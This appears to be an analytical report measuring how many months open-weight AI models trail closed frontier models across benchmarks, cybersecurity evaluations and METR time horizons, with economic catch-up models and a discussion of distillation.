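OpenAI lost first place three times between September 2024 and September 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held it for 16 days in the spring of 2025, before o3 went on sale. GPT-5 then put OpenAI well ahead, but its successor, GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored slightly lower. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.06 and led by almost three points. OpenAI regained first place 23 days after that with GPT-5.2. The standard version led by only a quarter of a point, but GPT-5.2 Pro,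 released the same day, led Google by two points.

OpenAI then held first place for 180 days, a little less than in its two earlier spells of 200 and 216 days. The third spell ended on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did not regain the lead. OpenAI held first place on 596 of the 719 days from the release of o1-preview to 1 September 2026, or 83%. The share would be the same without the Pro versions. The count of days is approximate because scores differ between editions. In the May edition, Google also led for two weeks in February and March 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the September edition puts that model 1.6 points below GPT-5.3 Codex.

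After September the lead changed more quickly. GPT-6 Astra took the ECI record for OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it for Anthropic on 9 November. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168, so Anthropic's score of 174 was about five months ahead of the trend. It was also at the very top of the range Epoch AI would have expected for the next record. OpenAI roughly matched it within eight days. The leader also depended on the test. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI still held the ECI record.

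Users had noticed a similar split earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of agentic work, but people found Claude more reliable in practice because Anthropic had worked longer on the software its model uses to carry out tasks. They credit that software with adding more than $65 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026.

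So the reply to R1, that OpenAI had already moved on, applied less and less to OpenAI in particular. Of Raschka's four open models, the first two were catching up with levels that OpenAI had reached first, and the last two were catching up with Anthropic. From mid-2026, two or three companies led the open models and kept overtaking one another. This makes little difference to a replicator, which is behind somebody either way, but it matters a great deal to OpenAI, because a customer who wants the best model can buy it elsewhere.

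### The Olympiad result of 2025

All these lags leave out models that companies had built but not released. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. For Claude Fable 5 they estimated 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. Outsiders usually can't tell how good an unreleased model is, but in July 2025 OpenAI showed what one could do.

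The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth seven points. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without internet access or other tools. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI and awarded 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

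OpenAI's lead over Google lasted two days. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini Deep Think model had also scored 35 points, and the contest's coordinators had graded those proofs.

An open model took longer because proofs were harder for replicators than the problems R1 had trained on. A proof often has no final answer for a program to check. DeepSeek trained a second model to grade proofs and point out their flaws. DeepSeek then checked whether those flaws were real, so that the grader could not earn rewards by inventing them. The model that wrote the proofs earned rewards for good grades and for judging its own work accurately, which taught it to find and repair mistakes before giving an answer.

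DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 as an open-weight model on 27 November 2025 and reported that it too had solved five of the six problems. That was 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost the same as the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. The match is slightly weaker than these figures suggest, because DeepSeek relied on its own graders and the problems and their solutions had been public for four months by November, whereas OpenAI's model was tested on them when they were new.

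The 131 days run from an announcement to a release, which favours OpenAI in the same way as dating o3 from its December preview.

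## Whether other tests show the same lag

On other tests, open-weight models are roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones, so the ECI's four to six months for early 2026 is near the short end. The lag is longest on private tests and long tasks. It hardly shows on contest mathematics, because the best models of both kinds now score close to 100%.

### How a public test can flatter a follower

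A benchmark uses a sample of questions to estimate a wider ability. If the questions and answers are on the web, a model may memorize some of them in training, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. Developers usually try to filter known test questions out of the training data, but copies and close variants can get through.

Training for a known test has a similar effect, even without a leak. A team can train its model on similar problems and keep whatever changes raise the score. The model gets better at those problems but may improve much less at others. Leading companies do this too, but a follower probably gains more from it, since the easiest way to show that it has caught up is to publish its scores on famous tests next to the leader's.

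Saturation hides differences between models even if nobody has trained for the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, rates them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8% of the time, a difference of less than 3 percentage points.

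### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind or eight?

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month it came out. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Content | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
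| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | grid puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek's model is close to Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and beats it in mathematics. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, none of which DeepSeek included in its own report. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles used here are private, but the hacking challenges are public, so leaked questions can't fully explain the gap.

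According to CAISI, the tests DeepSeek chose to report put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

DeepSeek acknowledged a longer lag than its own table suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as conceding that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Estimates of V4's lag therefore range from two to eight months, depending on the source.

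V4 Pro also scores just below GPT-5 on the ECI, which supports the longest of these lags. Overfitting to well-known tests may therefore distort a developer's own table of results much more than it distorts a broad index. But V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at mathematics, and these results can't distinguish that from overfitting.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead, which is a reason for some caution. But its results don't all favour American models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven tests.

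### CAISI's results for other open models

The same pattern appears with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The lag was barely visible on three mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 was within 1.5 points of GPT-5.5 and all the scores were above 95%.

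CAISI's earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from December 2025, included no estimate of the lag in months, but its scores are just as uneven. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93.1% to 91.8%) and was close to it on GPQA. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. It also trailed Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, on SWE-bench Verified.

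In the same table, CAISI gave the original R1 a score of 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek had reported 49.2%, which was part of the case that R1 had matched o1. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits, so DeepSeek's figure isn't necessarily wrong. But R1's result depended a lot on the set-up, which weakens DeepSeek's comparison with o1.

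### Private tests compared with public ones

In a broader comparison from about May 2026, researchers collected scores on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, most of them from Epoch AI's database. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5% apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. For example, they recorded a lag of 4.3 months when R1 reached scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach.

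This produced about 110 measurements. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, so their agreement makes it more likely that the lag really grew. The lag on the ECI also grew during 2025.

The difference between public and private tests is what one would expect if followers train harder for the tests they can see. There are other possible causes, however:

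- Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and some ARC puzzles may have leaked to companies with closed models when evaluators sent them through those companies' services. Both would make the private lag look too long.
- The private group includes all three benchmarks of general reasoning, the category with the longest lags, so the subject may matter as well as the secrecy.

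The method also gives longer lags than a simple count on release day. Suppose a leader scores 50% in January and 60% in June, and a follower that previously scored 45% reaches 60% in August. The follower is two months behind on release day. But the method also includes the lags at 50% and 55% in its average, because the follower passed those scores at the same time. The leader had reached 50% seven months earlier, so the average is longer than two months. This is why one measurement for Kimi K2.5 was about ten months, although the model was not that far behind when it came out.

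Some benchmarks had no results for some important models, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements were reliable. They overruled it in some cases where they thought it was too strict. Overall, 8 to 10 months looks more like an upper estimate of the lag than a typical one.

A new test by Epoch AI gives a figure in between. Models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for. In September 2026, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a large difference in scores.

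### How long a task the models can finish

METR, the evaluator that measures tasks by how long they take people, uses mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records their times. Then it runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

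Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t = h$ the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts. It measures how hard a task the model can manage. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

The table shows the horizons of OpenAI's models and the open models on METR's original set of tasks. Most of the figures come from data that METR published in June 2025, but those for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking come from Wikipedia's *METR*.

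| Released | Model | Horizon (minutes) | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 22 | 11–40 |
| 5 Dec 2024 | o1 | 39 | 18–82 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | R1 (open) | 27 | 14–51 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 92 | 46–169 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 (open) | 31 | 13–64 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (open) | 45 | not listed |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 58 | not listed |

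On METR's general autonomous tasks, R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, as it did on the ECI. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) rated R1 slightly better than o1-preview but only marginally better than V3, which had a time horizon of 18 minutes. Older open models had much shorter horizons. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released a week after o1-preview, had a horizon of 5 minutes.

After R1, the open models fell further behind on METR's time horizons than on the ECI. R1-0528 almost equalled o1 on the ECI, but its horizon is 8 minutes shorter than o1's. The first open model in the table to pass o1 is OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, 243 days after o1's release, and the first from another company is Kimi K2 Thinking, after 336 days. The true lag may be shorter, because METR's results don't include Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking, which matched o1 on the ECI after 232 days. Kimi K2 Thinking was less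 than 2 points behind o3 on the ECI, but its horizon is well under two-thirds of o3's.

In METR's data, Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind when it came out by a strict match, or eight if we count a near miss. OpenAI's o3 was the first model with a horizon above 58 minutes, and it came out 204 days before Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 255 days before Kimi K2 Thinking, had come within a few minutes of that level.

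When each model came out, OpenAI's best horizon was 1.5 times that of R1, 3 times that of R1-0528 and 2.4 times that of Kimi K2 Thinking. So for long tasks, the reply that OpenAI had already moved on became more accurate in the months after people first gave it.

METR's intervals are wide because they allow for the different results that another set of tasks might have given. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for o3 from 94 minutes to 121 and the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214. Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's old figure with GPT-5's new one would make GPT-5's time horizon look 3.7 times as long instead of 2.4, the same kind of error as mixing editions of the ECI. METR also spent only about one working day adapting its software to each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so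 it may have underrated them.

### Could a follower simply try twice?

A forum user, louismegatron, argued that Chinese models could do about as well on METR's tasks as the best American ones if run twice, and would still cost less. R1's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 27 minutes. If its attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 75% of the time on tasks of that length. The curve METR fitted to o3 gives a 76% success rate on those tasks, so under that assumption two attempts by R1 are about as good as one by o3.

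The attempts aren't independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. If it solves each of the remaining tasks half the time, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked. Trying twice may be a sensible way to save money, but it recovers only a small part of the lag.

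### Mozilla's estimate from METR's data

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a lag of about 4.4 months in September, based on trends in METR's data. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, called its calculation a simplified reproduction. It estimated that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months the horizon would then grow by a factor of

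$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open models should manage about 7 hours. That figure must come from extending the trend, because no open model had reached it in METR's tests. The last open model in the list of updates on METR's page, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, with a horizon of 58 minutes.

Mozilla also estimated that open models double their horizon every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That could happen, but a handful of open models, most from before 2026, is thin evidence for it. The 4.4-month figure is weaker evidence than the seven to eight months for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it describes a later date.

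Better data may not come soon. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks because too few of them are that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested open models on hacking since 2025. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. So open models were well behind at hacking in the months when R1 seemed close to o1. CAISI's results fit this, since R1 solved only 16.7% of the Cybench challenges.

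The newer range comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The other was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model in cybersecurity. UK AISI trusted this result less because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long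 task. But open models also did worse on METR's longer tasks than on the ECI, so the difference is probably real.

The open models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before that jump. Kimi K3 came closer in July but did not reach the new level. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network test, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It got through the whole network in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never took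 full control of the program, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 cases.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, said that it could build complete attacks on its own, and that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, five months earlier. The interval between the models was shorter, because the five months run to the date of the post, 29 September, and GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it. Two models that can both build an attack may still differ greatly in how often they succeed. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how fast the ability had spread, because it was explaining why it had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

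*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. That is at the long end of UK AISI's range for July, so it gives no sign that the lag kept shrinking after the summer. However, the two estimates come from different tests, and that difference could easily hide a change of a month or two.

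### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates compare open models with the closed frontier or with the best American models, not with OpenAI alone:

| Kind of test | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | best on each day, Jan–May 2026 | 4 with ties, 6 without |
| Nine public benchmarks | first to each score, to spring 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | first to each score, to spring 2026 | 8–10 |
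| Long tasks (METR's original set) | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 7–8 |
| Long tasks, trend (Mozilla) | all that METR had tested | 4.4 |
| Five subjects (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Apr 2026 | 8 |
| Four subjects (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity (UK AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3, Oct 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | best open models, Sept 2026 | about 7 |

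CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because of the choice of model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release and V4 Pro was eight and a half. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's average, and much of the difference would disappear if CAISI had tested Kimi K2.6 and also found it ahead of V4 Pro. The two agree almost exactly on GLM-5.2, which both match to GPT-5.2 if a tie on the ECI counts as a match.

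The match rule explains another part of the difference, as it does for Epoch AI's own two figures. CAISI and UK AISI look for an older model with similar results, which is closer to a tie than to a strict match. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, an open model had to reach each score. A tie rule would probably have given shorter lags on the private tests too.

The estimates also differ because UK AISI gives the lag at release, while Epoch AI gives an average running lag, which tends to be longer. None of them covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can neither confirm nor refute the much shorter lag that Raschka found for it.

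The lag does depend on the kind of work. Open models came closest in mathematics and on short, well-known tests, and fell further behind on tasks that take people hours and on problems unlike those in public benchmarks. For the first half of 2026, the best single estimate of the lag seems to be about six months, though seven or eight is more likely for long tasks.

### Whether one number is enough

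In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) objected to measuring the gap with a single number. He argued that the subjects that matter change every 12 to 18 months, from chat and simple mathematics to complex programming, and now to professional work such as accounting, law and healthcare. Tests for a subject improve the longer it stays in focus. An index can therefore show followers catching up on last year's subject while the leaders are already spending heavily on the next one, for which few good tests exist.

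Training methods make this worse. Models now gain much of their skill at programming and computer use in practice environments, where software sets a task and checks the result. Lambert says the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. If someone can build an environment that resembles a test in the index, the Chinese laboratories can keep up on that test. Professional work is harder to copy because the data is more often private.

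Lambert called the open models "genuinely strong" and did not think their scores were fake, though he said their developers focus slightly more on benchmarks. He said the models do unexpectedly well on countless obscure tests but very badly on a few, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. High scores can be misleading for closed models too. Google's Gemini 3 had excellent results, but few people used it for the agent work that companies were paying for.

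The objection is a good one, but the lag is still meaningful. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI was ahead in general needs some average, and an average over many tests is better than a developer's own selection. That average doesn't help much in choosing a model for a particular job. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a public vote on website code when it came out in July 2026, so there was no lag for that work. On a test of professional work graded by experts, however, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, which means that graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time.

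## Why copying each step can leave a steady gap

Open models have matched each of OpenAI's main releases from o1-preview to GPT-5.4, yet they are still months behind. A theory that two economists published in 1966 explains how a follower can keep copying successfully but never catch up while the leader keeps advancing.

### Copying slows down as the gap shrinks

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner. They compared the best technology known, $T$, with the technology in actual use, $A$. Here $T$ can stand for the leader's level and $A$ for the follower's. The leader's level grows at a constant rate $\lambda$, and the follower closes a fraction $\varphi$ of the remaining gap per unit of time:

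$$T(t) = T_0 e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,(T - A)$$

Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives the follower's growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \varphi\,\frac{T - A}{A}$$

A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader, which narrows the gap. But a narrower gap leaves less to copy, so its growth slows. The process settles when both sides grow at the same rate, $\lambda$:

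$$\varphi\,\frac{T - A}{A} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{T - A}{A} = \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}$$

To put numbers on this, let $T$ and $A$ be the length of task each side's best model can complete. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year, and 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length when the index launched. Task length therefore grows about sevenfold a year, which makes $\lambda$ about 2. Suppose $\varphi$ is also 2. If the leader's model can now complete tasks of 100 minutes, its level is rising at a rate of 200% a year, and the follower's growth depends on where it stands:

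| Follower's level (minutes) | Gap (minutes) | Follower's gain per year at this moment | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 150 | 600% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 200% |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The follower at 25 minutes is catching up, and the one at 80 is falling behind. Only the follower at 50 keeps pace. Its gap is 100% of its own level, and that percentage equals $\lambda/\varphi$.

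The lag in time, $L$, follows from asking how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level:

$$e^{\lambda L} = \frac{T}{A} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\varphi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{\ln(1 + \lambda/\varphi)}{\lambda}$$

When both rates are 2, the lag is 4.2 months, and lowering $\varphi$ to 1.2 raises it to 5.9 months. These lags are close to Epoch AI's two figures for early 2026, four months with ties and six without, but only because $\varphi$ was chosen to fit them. With $\varphi$ at 1.2, the follower would close half the gap in about seven months if the leader stopped improving.

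The gap $\lambda/\varphi$ can disappear only if the leader stops advancing or copying becomes faster without limit. Doubling $\varphi$ from 2 to 4 cuts the lag from 4.2 months to 2.4, where it stays. Reducing the gap to 1% would require a $\varphi$ of 200, which means closing half of any gap every 30 hours.

The years 2023 and 2024 provided a natural test of the first case, because the frontier hardly rose beyond GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this mostly to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster, not smarter. As the equation predicts, open models closed the gap, first with Llama 3.1-405B and then in December 2024 with DeepSeek's V3, which scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI had reopened the gap by releasing o1-preview.

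The equation also implies that a follower who gets unusually close will lose ground afterwards. R1 was only 46 days behind OpenAI at release, and later open models in 2025 were 100 days behind or more. This is consistent with the equation, but a single case is weak evidence.

Nelson and Phelps called their equations "excessively simple", and two of the simplifications matter here. First, the leader's pace doesn't depend on what followers do, whereas a real company may speed up when a rival gets close. Second, the follower only copies. If it caught up, $T - A$ would be zero and it would stop improving, so the equation rules out overtaking.

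### When a follower can overtake

Followers do sometimes overtake leaders, and *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) describes one way this can happen. In its theory, a country gets better at a technology by using it, and most of that experience stays within its borders, so the leading country pulls further ahead for as long as the technology stays the same. Then a new technology arrives with more potential, but at first it is less productive than the old one is for the experienced leader.

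The leader's firms have no reason to switch to the new technology, but the follower's firms pay lower wages and have less experience with the old one to give up. If wages in the leading country are 1.5 times as high, the new technology is profitable in the lagging country as soon as it is more than two-thirds as productive as the leader's old one. The follower adopts it, gains experience and eventually passes the leader. The economists' historical example is eighteenth-century Holland, which prospered from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

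They listed four conditions for this. The wage difference must be large, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must not help much with the new, and the new technology must have much more potential.

Reasoning models clearly met only the last of these conditions. OpenAI introduced them itself, and o1 was far better than GPT-4o at contest mathematics from the start, so the new approach looked productive to the leader. Experience with ordinary language models helped a great deal, because training a reasoning model requires a strong starting model. Chinese companies may have lower costs because they pay lower salaries, but they have more trouble getting advanced chips. So there was little reason to expect a replicator to leapfrog OpenAI in 2024 or 2025, even though several came close.

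Anthropic's rise looks more like the Dutch case. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic never competed for the top scores on reasoning tests. While OpenAI and Google took turns in first place, it worked on making Claude the default tool for programming, and coding agents later became the most valuable part of the market. Cheap labour played no part in this, but Anthropic had less to lose by focusing on something else because it wasn't leading on reasoning tests. However, it was developing its own product, not replicating OpenAI's.

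### From o1 to o3 in 99 days

OpenAI announced o3 only 99 days after it presented o1. The main change it described was a roughly tenfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI called this "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL", because it had earlier scaled up pretraining, the first and usually much larger stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examined whether the tenfold figure referred to all of o3's training or only to reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart of AIME accuracy against training compute, the earliest version of o1 scored around 25% with about 10,000 times less compute than the final o3. A model with so little total training could hardly have solved any of the problems, so the chart almost certainly counted only reinforcement learning.

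A tenfold increase was affordable because the starting cost was so low. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000 for all the extra training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* contrasts the $1 million with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining a single model. If o1's extra training cost about as much as R1's, which is only a guess, ten times as much would have been $3 million to $10 million. OpenAI and many of its followers could afford that without building anything new.

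The 99 days also make OpenAI look faster than it was. It had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, and it could have started on o3 before it announced o1.

Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in reinforcement learning to slow. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. At a tenfold increase every four months, a company would reach that level in about nine months. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as training budgets in general, about fourfold a year, and the next tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four.

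Accuracy seems to rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase, so progress should then have slowed. The ECI still showed no sign of this in September 2026. Better data and algorithms probably prevented a slowdown, which Epoch AI had considered possible.

### What followers could copy openly

The first replicators had to find a method themselves, but later ones had DeepSeek's paper and R1, which anyone could use to generate worked solutions for training another model.

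Epoch AI compared R1 with two American models that used material of this kind:

| Model | Developer | Reinforcement learning (operations) | Compared with pretraining | Source of worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% | mostly its own |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | about 10²³ | under 1% | R1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% | o3-mini |

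Nvidia's model scored comparably to R1 and o1 with about a sixth of R1's reinforcement learning. Microsoft's model used less than a six-thousandth as much as R1 and still did well on benchmarks. A team that starts from somebody else's solutions can evidently skip much of the trial and error. But neither model advanced the state of the art, and Epoch AI warned against using them to estimate how much computation o1 or o3 had needed.

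Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote that many Chinese laboratories also build on innovations their competitors publish. He wrote that technical secrets spread in Silicon Valley too, but through conversations between friends after work. Open publication should make $\varphi$ larger for every follower, including those with no contacts in the leading companies.

### How much distillation explains

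Distillation helps most on problems that a model never solves by itself. Reinforcement learning gets stuck on these problems, but a stronger model's solution shows the model how to solve them.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows both how well this can work and how little it can do. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open model from Meta, on reasoning written by three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The scores are percentages:

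| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

On arithmetic, the reasoning was worth about 50 points more than the answers alone. On competition problems it was worth between 1 and 5. The small model could imitate the solutions to easy problems but got little from the hard ones. (Part of the large gain may also have come from learning how to set out an answer, since a score below 1% on school arithmetic is suspiciously low.)

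A larger student would presumably have gained more on MATH. *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of content recommendation systems, found that the benefit depended on both the teacher's level and the student's capacity. Distillation improved students of every size, but the bigger ones stayed ahead. If language models behave the same way, a follower still needs to build a large model of its own to benefit much from a strong teacher.

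A student model can outperform its teacher if it also learns from something else. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained 30 students to classify sprays of particles from colliders, and all 30 did better with a teacher than without one. The study notes that a student can surpass its teacher because it also learns from the correct labels. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a language model improved even with teachers that were smaller than itself or had seen less text, provided that training struck the right balance between the teacher's predictions and ordinary text.

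For a reasoning model, a program that checks the final answer serves the same purpose as a correct label. A follower can first train its model on the leader's solutions, which is distillation, and then improve it further by training on problems with checkable answers. Distillation therefore sets no firm limit on the follower, but to exceed the teacher's level, the follower has to do its own training with its own chips and problems.

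The leader can also make its models harder to copy. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the chain of thought, which gives some protection. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learn less from summaries than from the full reasoning, though still a fair amount. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a stronger defence, in which a model writes out good reasoning and then rewrites it to be less useful for training. Students trained on the rewritten version did worse, but asking the model to write less useful reasoning in a single step had almost no effect.

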